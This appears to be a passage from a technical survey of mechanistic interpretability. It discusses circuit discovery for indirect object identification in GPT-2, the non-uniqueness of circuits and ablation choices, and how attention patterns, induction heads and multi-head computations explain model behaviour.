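The standard test case is indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John from earlier sections. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The prompts follow 15 templates, and the right name comes first in some and second in others. For comparison, researchers put three different names into the same template, so none repeats.

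Wang and colleagues (2022) started at the output and used path patching to find the attention heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. Their circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 heads, sorted into seven classes. For example, "S-inhibition" heads suppress the repeated name, and "name-mover" heads copy the other name to the output. At the time, this was the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish. The circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, though they acknowledged that gaps remained.

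### Automatic searches

Because this work is slow, later researchers automated it. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), from 2023, starts with the whole graph and tests the edges one at a time, from the output back to the input. It replaces each edge's value with the one from the comparison prompt and uses KL divergence to measure how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

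Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing each edge separately. It scores edges with the same kind of gradient-based estimate that researchers use for neurons, then keeps the highest-scoring edges. Scoring every edge in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task to compare ACDC with a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients. In the four largest of the five models, EAP circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent.

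Mask optimisation treats the search as a training problem. Each edge gets an adjustable score that sets how likely it is to stay. Gradient descent adjusts all the scores together while the model's weights stay fixed, so that the model still gives the right output with as few edges as possible. One method, Edge Pruning, gives deleted edges an average value or a value from a comparison prompt. Another, DiscoGP, sets them to zero, so it searches for sheaves.

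Changing many edges together can reveal circuits that one-at-a-time deletion misses. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a network with three parts and the output

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

For x between 0 and 1, the output equals x. Deleting only the first part gives 0, deleting only the second gives 2x, and deleting only the third gives 0, so a search that deletes one part at a time keeps all three. But deleting the first two together gives the correct output, x.

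### The assumption of a single mechanism

A phrase such as "*the* circuit for indirect object identification" implies that a model has one mechanism for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis, and point out that the field's benchmarks depend on it too. Some benchmarks score a circuit by how closely it matches a known one. Others reward the smallest circuit that performs the task, which assumes that ever smaller circuits would converge on a single core. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds that the usual workflow averages each edge's score over all the prompts and returns one circuit, without checking whether the model handles every prompt the same way.

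Chen and colleagues tested the assumption by searching for a second sheaf that avoids the first. They took DiscoGP's training objective and added a fourth term:

loss = fidelity + λₛ·sparsity + λ_c·completeness + λₒ·overlap

overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in the first sheaf

The first three terms penalise wrong answers, extra edges, and leaving the rest of the model able to do the task. In the overlap term, σ(l_e) is the current strength of edge e, between 0 and 1, and |E| is the number of edges in the graph. This term therefore adds a penalty for every edge that the search reuses.

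On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, one sheaf had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289. Each ranked the right name above the other name on 100 per cent of prompts. The two sheaves share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Removing either sheaf from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, close to guessing between two names. On eight other sets of prompts, about grammar and Python code, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, and every sheaf scored above 91 per cent.

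DiscoGP finds different sheaves even without the penalty, though the penalty makes them differ more. Two ordinary searches from different random starting points found sheaves that overlapped by 18.5 per cent on the indirect object task, and both were again 100 per cent accurate.

### Three edges, none of them indispensable

A weaker version of the assumption allows the details to vary around a fixed core. Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches with the penalty and found only 11 edges that all 20 sheaves shared. They interpret this as evidence against a common core, but random sets of this size would almost never share even one edge across all 20, and the 11 edges alone scored above 90 per cent.

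From those 11, they extracted a sheaf of three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to late attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. The sheaf by itself scored 86.7 per cent.

Cutting any one of the three edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, so no single edge is necessary. Cutting any two reduced accuracy to between 31 and 32 per cent. The edges form a single chain, which one cut already breaks, so the further loss from a second cut must come from other routes that use the same edges.

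The three edges are harder to do without as a group. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, it found no sheaf that scored above 80 per cent. They then split the prompts by the order of the names and found small, accurate sheaves without the three edges for each order. They conclude that the core looks essential only when researchers combine the two kinds of prompt. However, splitting the prompts also makes the task easier. If the right name always comes first, a sheaf can succeed by choosing the first name, without detecting which name appears twice. For the mixed task, the evidence is compatible with a small core and wide variation in the other edges.

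### Why many circuits might give the same answer

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation based on counting. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. A graph with 40 edges contains about 848 million possible circuits of 10 edges. If we sort these circuits by their effect on one logit difference into 1,000 narrow intervals, at least one must contain more than 847,000 circuits with nearly the same effect. When an interval contains enough circuits, some of them must have few edges in common. Small differences in their logits don't change the answer as long as the right name leads by a wide enough margin.

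This counting argument makes it plausible that a behaviour has more than one circuit, but doesn't establish it for GPT-2. If the circuits have to match on one output, there are 1,000 intervals, and if they have to match on two, there are a million combinations. The proof counts one removable edge for each head and MLP, which gives GPT-2 Small 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each output needs at least two intervals, so the proof no longer guarantees that two circuits agree once they have to match on 156 outputs, and a few hundred prompts would exceed that. The proof also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption. Most of the support for the claim therefore comes from the experiments.

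### When evidence can't identify the explanation

Statisticians would call this an identifiability problem. Evidence identifies an explanation if it rules out every rival. Often it only narrows the possibilities to what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that we can't distinguish with the available tests.

The three-part network above is a small example. For x between 0 and 1, the first part alone and the third part alone each return x. These two circuits share no parts, and both have perfect scores. At x = −1, the full network and the third part return −1, while the first part returns 0. Testing a wider range of inputs would identify the right circuit here.

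Testing more inputs doesn't always separate rival explanations of a network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on Boolean functions and listed every candidate explanation. These functions have so few possible inputs that extra test cases would probably not have ruled out the rivals. As Makou and colleagues summarise the results, a single network could contain several circuits that made no errors, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations rose steeply with the size of the network.

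*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends this kind of exhaustive test to pretrained language models from three families by trying every subset of a chosen group of neurons. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Whether a behaviour has only one circuit may therefore vary from prompt to prompt, even within one model and task.

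### Backup heads

Transformers contain redundancy. Wang and colleagues found "backup" name-mover heads in GPT-2 that normally do little but take over when researchers ablate the main name-movers. Later researchers named this kind of compensation the hydra effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that the size of the effect varies between inputs, so the result of an ablation depends on both what the removed component did and how the rest of the model responds to its removal.

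Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves differ from backup heads, which respond to damage, because all the sheaves are present and active when the model runs normally. But their own removal test is evidence against independent mechanisms working side by side. Removing the first sheaf takes away only 96 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges, so the second should keep working if it is a complete mechanism inside the model. Instead, accuracy falls to chance. Either those 96 edges are essential (they probably include the three-edge chain), or the second sheaf works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

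### Finding a circuit or building one

The second possibility leads to the most serious objection to the sheaf results. A search that can switch off any combination of about 32,500 edges might build a subnetwork that does the task rather than find the one the model uses. Zero is also an unusual value for most edges, so a sheaf operates under conditions that never occur when the model reads text.

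The three-edge sheaf may be a case of this. It includes an edge into head 10.7's value input but none into its query or key. Without those, the head can't pick out particular tokens and presumably averages over all of them, which include "John" twice and "Mary" once. Earlier researchers had found that this head lowers the logits of words it attends to, so it would lower "John" more than "Mary", leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. In the intact model, the same head attends selectively and tends to lower the logit of the right name. If this account is correct, the sheaf gets the right answer by a method that contributes little to the full model's success.

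The table uses results from Chen and colleagues to show how much repeated searches on the indirect object task agreed under different conditions. The number of searches may differ between methods, so the fairest comparisons are between the two rows for each method.

| Method | Condition | Average accuracy | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
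| ACDC | Deleted edges take values from another prompt | 90.8% | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC | Deleted edges carry zero | 87.5% | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning | Match the full output distribution | 97.0% | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning | Get the task right | 98.7% | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| DiscoGP | Zeros, no overlap penalty | 100.0% | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| DiscoGP | Zeros, overlap penalty | 99.6% | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |

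Zero ablation and a narrow measure of success both greatly increase the disagreement. When ACDC uses values from another prompt, almost half of an average circuit's edges appear in every run, compared with 14 per cent when it uses zeros. Edge Pruning shows a similar drop, from 45 to 11 per cent, when it has to get only the task right instead of matching the whole output distribution. These results support the objection, because a less constrained search has more ways to succeed. Chen and colleagues interpret the Edge Pruning result differently. They think matching the whole distribution forces the search to keep edges that have nothing to do with choosing a name, which makes the circuits look more consistent than they are.

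Even in the stricter conditions, about half of a typical circuit's edges change between runs. The ACDC runs differed only in the order in which the heads within a layer were examined, which has no meaning in the model. So a behaviour can still have more than one circuit without zeros or an overlap penalty, though the circuits differ far less than the figure of 4.1 per cent suggests.

### The ablation is part of the question

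The same circuit can look excellent or worthless depending on how the ablation is done. Miller and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect object task. The original score of 87 per cent came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with average values at particular token positions. Changing these choices produced scores above 100 per cent and below zero. Ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating heads, while using values from a single other prompt gave lower scores than using averages. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports an even sharper conflict, in which zero ablation and ablation with values from other prompts gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

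Miller and colleagues investigated which ablation is right using tiny transformers whose weights come from a known program instead of from training. One of them computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge supplies the attention head only with each character's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so substituting another prompt's value changes nothing and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Setting the edge to zero deletes the positions and breaks the computation, so the edge has to stay in. Both circuits are correct, but they explain different things. The circuit without the edge explains how the model processes the characters when the positions are already available, and the circuit with it explains the whole computation. Three automatic methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once they searched with the same ablation used to define it.

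In the indirect object identification task, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". A circuit for this task has to work out that a name comes next if the test replaces activations outside the circuit with zeros, but not if it replaces them with averages from similar sentences, which already carry that information.

Scores on single prompts vary even more, and some reach tens of thousands of per cent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces most of the extreme values to division by a number near zero. If the full model's metric changes by 0.01 between two prompts and the circuit's changes by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, or 2,100 per cent, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. An extreme score on one prompt may therefore mean only that the full model barely responded to the change in that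 prompt.

### Different edges, same computation

The copying experiments by Makou and colleagues are some of the best controlled on this question. Five Pythia models read a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated tokens, then A B C, and have to produce D. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC with values from corrupted prompts instead of zeros. They drew the tokens from four frequency ranges or from a mixture of all four, and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits.

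In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three searches on the same range, but each circuit did about as well on the other searches' test data as on its own. The circuits are not arbitrary sets of edges, since each one beat 100 random subgraphs of the same size, and removing any of them reduced the model's accuracy to below half a per cent.

Makou and colleagues then looked for edges that the circuits shared. Those that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99 per cent or more of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. They included most of the attention heads that earlier work had linked to copying. To check the method, the researchers also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and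 the circuit search detected the difference. This makes it less likely that the method overlooks distinct mechanisms.

Their explanation is that several edges can do the same job and ACDC arbitrarily keeps some of them. If so, two circuits with different edges can be incomplete descriptions of the same computation. Hu and colleagues cite other work in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable during training and across model sizes while the components carrying it out changed. Chen and colleagues' sheaves may also differ less than their edges suggest, since the original pair shared 64 per cent of their heads and MLPs. But each sheaf used around 70 per cent of these components, so random selections of that size would have overlapped by about 54 per cent. The agreement is therefore only modest evidence of a common mechanism.

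The choice between edges and components also affects whether a circuit seems complete. Makou and colleagues ran two tests on the edges common to all five conditions. They first kept only those edges, then kept every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. In the largest model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher in the second test. Researchers who name a few edges but test whole components are therefore testing a much larger circuit than the one they name.

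### One task, several computations

A model may also use different mechanisms for different versions of a task, which is separate from having several circuits that explain the same prompts. Wu and colleagues looked for a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The prompts fell into two groups of sentence templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The researchers also found that circuits depended on the template in the indirect object task and a number-comparison task.

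These results are evidence against a single circuit for a task as people define it, even if each template has a stable circuit. They also suggest that averaging over templates can mix several computations. Wu and colleagues tried models trained to have mostly zero weights. Such models tend to have smaller circuits, but they still used different circuits for different templates. However, the finding depends on how the researchers chose the edges, which they ranked by gradient-based scores. Makou and colleagues' experiments also show that low overlap alone doesn't prove that two computations differ.

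### What a faithful circuit establishes

A good circuit shows that certain edges are sufficient for a behaviour, given a set of prompts, a measure of success and a rule for replacing everything else. Changing any of these can change the result, so they are part of the claim. If the model fails without the circuit, that is evidence that the circuit is necessary, but this test is easier to pass than it seems. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that the rest of the model scored low whichever method had chosen the circuit, even for methods that chose poor circuits. As in the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues, neither result shows that the circuit is the only mechanism.

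Researchers can make stronger claims by repeating the search, keeping the edges that recur, and then testing each circuit on prompts not used to find it. This matters most when they use a circuit to control the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues describe a circuit intervention that promoted plural verbs on one sentence but shifted the model towards singular verbs on another.

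## Attention patterns and attention heads

Wang and colleagues built their circuit for the indirect object task from attention heads, assuming that each head is one working part. Researchers also explain outputs with a smaller unit, the attention pattern that a head computes on one input, or a larger one, a computation that several heads share. The choice of unit matters because attribution graphs that hold attention patterns fixed can't show why information moved between tokens.

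### Where to look and what to copy

A head's four weight matrices work in pairs. The query and key matrices form the QK part, which determines where the head looks. For a head at position d, the score of position s is

z(d, s) = x(d)ᵀ W_QK x(s) / √k, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

where x(d) and x(s) are the residual-stream vectors that enter the layer and k is the number of dimensions in the head. Many recent models also rotate the queries and keys according to position, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens as well. The softmax function turns the scores into the attention pattern:

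A(d, s) = exp z(d, s) / Σ exp z(d, s′)

with the sum running over every position s′ up to d. The value and output matrices form the OV part, which determines what the head copies. It adds

Σ A(d, s) · W_OV x(s), with W_OV = W_O W_V

to the residual stream at d.

Softmax makes each position's share of attention depend on the other positions' scores as well as its own. If there are only two positions and they score 3 and 1, the first gets 88 per cent of the attention. If the second scores 5 instead, the first gets 12 per cent, although its own score hasn't changed.

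### What a pattern leaves out

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to one token and 0.1 to another. Copying the first token's vector in full would raise the right answer's logit by 0.1, and copying the second's would raise it by 5. The actual contributions are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the second token contributes over five times as much despite getting far less attention.

Changing a head's attention pattern may also leave a logit unchanged. If copying either of two tokens would raise the logit by 2, the head adds 2 however it divides its attention between them.

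A third problem is that the vector at a position can hold information from elsewhere in the text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. The head was responding to a mismatch between the two countries, but the attention pattern showed only a link between "Ivory" and "a".

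### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information forward. A single attention layer then averaged the network's vectors to produce a prediction, and people often highlighted the words with the most attention as the reasons for it. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that attention that explains a prediction should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that a different attention pattern should lead to a different prediction.

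Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, both figures rose to about 0.65. This is probably because a recurrent network's vector for one word also contains information about the others, so attention to that position isn't attention to that word alone.

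Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention proportions for each text. They also searched for the pattern that differed most from the original while leaving the prediction almost unchanged, and often found a very different one. For one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and get the same prediction. The clearest exception was a task with medical records, where changing the pattern affected positive diagnoses of diabetes, probably because a few words provided most of the evidence.

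Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative patterns were made separately for each text, with no evidence that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention can offer an explanation without being the only one. They found that attention hardly mattered on some of the tasks. On news articles, for example, giving every word equal attention lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the pattern on that task couldn't reveal much.

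Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained a second recurrent model to match the first one's predictions while using a different attention pattern. It succeeded, though its patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. To see whether the patterns were equally useful, Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied them to a simple network that processed each word without its context.

| Attention supplied to the simple network | F1, film reviews | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
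|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.888 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

Except on anaemia, the original patterns were much more useful than the alternatives. This is good evidence that attention carries information about which words matter for the task, but not that the original model's prediction depended on those proportions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also caution anyone who wants one faithful explanation from attention. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both allow that attention may be a plausible account of a prediction and neither shows that it is a faithful one.

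Later work mostly supported the sceptics. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites 2019 experiments by Serrano and Smith in which removing words with high attention often had little effect on the prediction, while removing words with low attention sometimes ruined it. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran studies with people on tasks where attention agreed with other measures of importance, and still concluded that attention was unsuitable as an explanation.

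These results don't transfer directly to current language models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of the experiments in the dispute used encoder models that classify text. A large language model has thousands of heads over many layers, so there is no single pattern to read as a list of reasons. Researchers have mostly stopped reading patterns this way and instead remove heads or change their inputs. Singh's survey of attention methods, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), notes that seeing the proportions is not the same as having a causal explanation. But patterns are still relevant to what current models do, since in several of the experiments below, altering only the inputs to a pattern changes the model's answer.

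### How an induction head works

The "Aunt Sally" prompt from the section on paths is an example of induction, where a model that has seen the sequence A B becomes more likely to predict B after a second A. Here the second "Aunt" leads Haiku to predict "Sally". The mechanism needs two heads, one in an earlier layer than the other.

1. At "Sally", a *previous-token head* attends to "Aunt" and adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding word was "Aunt".
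2. At the second "Aunt", the *induction head* computes a query that matches the key of any position whose preceding word was "Aunt". "Sally" gets a high score.
3. The induction head's OV part copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt" and raises its logit.

The induction head depends on the first head, which adds information about the previous word to the vector at "Sally". Without that information, the key at "Sally" would be the same after "Aunt" as after any other word. Researchers call this link K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. The induction head's own attention pattern shows only the jump back to "Sally", so it leaves out the first head's step.

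Ablation provides some of the evidence that models depend on induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. Zeroing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect, so the drop wasn't just the result of removing that many heads.

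Kamath and colleagues tested the second step in Haiku. They suppressed the latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only where these fed the keys of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to intervene on between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, and they suspect that others were compensating. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. Many heads therefore carry out induction in a large model, even if each one fits the description above.

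Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in Haiku's early layers usually match identical tokens, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The QK part had matched the two words by sound, and the OV part copied the line break. Other heads matched words across languages, or matched "aunt" with "uncle".

Induction heads explain less than function-vector heads about how a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt. Function-vector heads carry a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the two groups, which overlap little, although heads in one group also tend to score fairly high on the measure for the other. To separate them, the paper excludes the top induction heads from the function-vector group and the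 top function-vector heads from the induction group. Over 19 language tasks, removing function-vector heads harmed performance more than removing induction heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same in three more models. But removing induction heads did more to reduce the advantage a model gets from a long context, and the loss grew with a token's position in the text. This fits how induction heads work, since a longer text contains more sequences to repeat.

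An induction-like attention pattern does not by itself show that a head contributes to the model's behaviour. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) therefore keeps each head's attention pattern and zeroes only what the head copies, then compares the result with that of the same ablation on random heads.

### Tracing a score to pairs of latents

Kamath and colleagues use an SAE to write the residual-stream vectors at the query and key positions as sums of latents, which splits each attention score into a sum over pairs:

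z(d, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for bias and error

Here aᵢ is the activation of latent i at the query position, bⱼ is the activation of latent j at the key position, and vᵢ and vⱼ are their directions. For example, suppose one query latent has the value 2, two key latents have the values 3 and 1, and the weights connect the query latent to them with strengths of 0.5 and −1. The two pairs then contribute 3 and −2, so the score is 1 before dividing by the constant.

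An attention score can have several independent causes. For example, when a prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". A "Mary" latent at the query matches a "token after Mary" latent at the key. Separately, "name of an aunt or uncle" latents at the query and key match each other. The cross-pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little to the score.

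Haiku answers "Yes" to the question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the colour is red. Using this method, Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when the two clashed. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear sign of that. In the yellow version, they changed only the query inputs to these heads, suppressing a "yellow" latent and adding a "red" one. Attention shifted from the first set of heads to the second, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

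This is much better evidence than shuffling a pattern, because the intervention changed attention without changing the information that the heads copied. The change in attention therefore caused the answer to change, so in the banana case the attention pattern is a step in the computation.

However, the method explains attention scores, which softmax then turns into proportions. A researcher who knows why one position scored 3 still doesn't know whether it will get 88 or 12 per cent of the attention, because that depends on the other positions' scores. Those scores are available, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way of finding the ones that matter. Their results also depend on the SAE's latents, which have the problems already described.

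### Heads with more than one job

Early studies encouraged researchers to treat heads as natural units. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes that some heads in BERT attended to a fixed relative position or to words in a particular grammatical relation. But a head that looks specialised on one kind of text may do other things on another.

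Luger and colleagues examined an attention head in Haiku that researchers already knew from work on how the model breaks lines. On ordinary text, the head did three unrelated things. It attended from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model calculate line width. It also linked the pieces of long words, such as "ability" and "interpret", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "776" and "1". Its queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, so the three seem to be distinct within the head as well.

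A head that performs several unrelated functions is polysemantic, but this doesn't require superposition. The head can write in many directions, and later components can read each one separately. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later components need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

Even a clear label can fail to predict what a head does. The latents suggested that the head would join the two tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the patterns nor the latents had revealed that limit.

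The head that responded to "Ivory" was harder to describe. It was tested on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them was actually in another. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. Yet many passages on which the head was most active didn't clearly fit this rule, and some weren't about places at all, so the experiment had isolated only part of what the head does.

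A third head, by contrast, may be more unified than it first looked. It was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but it also copied sentiment labels and tracked speakers in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think it may have one general function, copying content that the model has marked as relevant, but they don't have a description precise enough to test.

### One computation in several heads

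An attention head can combine several behaviours, and a single behaviour can be spread over several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Goodfire, 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues looked for behaviours spread over several heads in a four-layer language model with six heads per layer. They split every weight matrix except the embedding and unembedding into *parameter subcomponents*, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. They trained these subcomponents so that the model needs only a few of them on any input.

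A query or key subcomponent covers all the heads in its layer. The score in head h is then a sum over pairs:

z_h(d, s) = Σ q_c(d) · k_c′(s) · w_h(c, c′)

where q_c(d) is the response of query subcomponent c at position d, k_c′(s) is the response of key subcomponent c′ at position s, and w_h(c, c′) is the strength of their connection in head h. Only the last term differs between heads. For example, if the responses are 2 and 3 and the connection is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the pair adds 3 to the score in the first head and 1.2 in the second. The strength also depends on the distance between the two positions.

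The paper describes three behaviours in layer 1, which is the second layer because the numbering starts at 0.

Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 are both needed on more than 96 per cent of tokens, and they connect most strongly over short distances. The effect is largest in head 1, which gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, but it also appears in other heads, so calling head 1 *the* previous-token head would leave out their contribution. Ablating query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any other query subcomponent changed average attention very little. Subtracting only the contribution of the 316 and 329 pair from the attention scores removed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it.

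**Attending to the last syntax boundary.** The same query subcomponent also connects to key subcomponent 119, which responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and head 4 attends to ones much further back. Attending to these boundaries could help the model close a bracket or continue a list.

**Recognising "it is" and "there is".** Query subcomponent 308 responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "exists". It connects to one key subcomponent for "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there". This behaviour is much less spread out across heads. It is mainly in head 3, with a smaller part in head 5. The detector is crude, because a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

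The evidence is strongest for the first behaviour, because an ablation confirmed it. The evidence for the other two comes mostly from the weights and from inspecting prompts. However, query subcomponent 316 also takes part in the second behaviour, so ablating it doesn't test the first behaviour alone. Subtracting a single pair is more specific, but it shows only which terms produce the attention, not whether the model's predictions depend on them.

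A model may repeat one attention pattern in several heads because each head can read only a small part of the residual stream, so several heads with a similar pattern could carry more information from the previous token than one. Bushnaq and colleagues compared what the heads read and found slight support for this, as most of the heads overlapped no more than random matrices would.

Evidence from larger models is less direct. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a sparse model to predict the output of an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. Each latent could move between tokens using a mixture of the heads' patterns. When they restricted each latent to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active latents for the same accuracy, and the latents were harder to interpret. They took this as evidence that attention features are spread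 over heads, though some of the gap may reflect the greater flexibility of a mixture.

In 2026 Luger and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they still had no confirmed example, in a real large language model, of a behaviour that is hard to understand in any single head and becomes clear only when several heads are taken together. The previous-token behaviour doesn't qualify, even though it appears in several heads, because it is visible in each of them. The Goodfire results show that a head can be too small a unit for counting behaviours, but they don't show that single heads are unreadable.

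The boundaries between heads remain useful in some cases. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed the weights of GPT-2 Small without using labels from the indirect object circuit. They recovered pieces that detect a repeated name, perform induction, suppress the repeated name and copy the other name. These pieces lay in heads that earlier work had given the same roles.

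### Comparing heads by their weights

Two heads can work together only if the later one reads what the earlier one writes. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure this without running the model on any text. In GPT-2 Small, a head writes to 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and its queries, keys and values each read from 64. The projection kernel measures the overlap between two such subspaces:

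PK = Σ cos² θᵢ, summed from i = 1 to 64

where the θᵢ are the angles between the closest pairs of directions in the two subspaces. It is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random ones would score about 5.3 on average.

The older composition score, from Elhage and colleagues, also depends on the size of the weights. Suppose an earlier head writes to direction 1 with strength 10 and to direction 2 with strength 1. A later head that reads directions 1 and 3 equally has a composition score of 0.70 with it, and one that reads directions 2 and 3 equally has a score of 0.07. The projection kernel is 1 in both cases, because the earlier and later heads share one direction.

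In a two-layer model without MLPs, the kernel was high for only two of the head pairs compared, each made up of a previous-token head and the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs and noisier for the rest. In GPT-2 Small, the kernel also linked previous-token heads to induction heads. It also linked a head that suppresses the repeated name to the name-mover heads. Because the kernel uses no prompts, these results independently support the two-head account of induction.

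The kernel was less informative about what passes into a later head's values, where nearly all the strongest links involved at least one head with no known role. It also ignores the size of the weights, which can mislead because a direction that carries almost nothing counts as much as one that carries a lot. Most importantly, a shared subspace shows that two heads could communicate, but not that they do so on a given text.

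### What each unit explains

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the attention pattern correctly shows which position a head took information from, but not whether that information affected the answer or why the head attended there. Calling a head an induction head is a stronger claim, because it implies that the same weights will do the same thing on other prompts. Ablation can test this claim, and it holds up well for literal repetition, but a name based on one task doesn't reliably predict what the head does elsewhere.

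A computation shared between heads can explain why several attention patterns change together, as they did when Bushnaq and colleagues ablated one query subcomponent. To describe such a computation, a researcher must first divide the residual stream or the weights into parts, and any mistake in that division carries over into the explanation.

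## Reading weights directly

The projection kernel compares attention heads without running the model on any text. Some researchers hope to explain whole networks in a similar way. *Zoom In* (2020), an early essay on circuits in image models, argued that studying the connections between neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in a network's weights.

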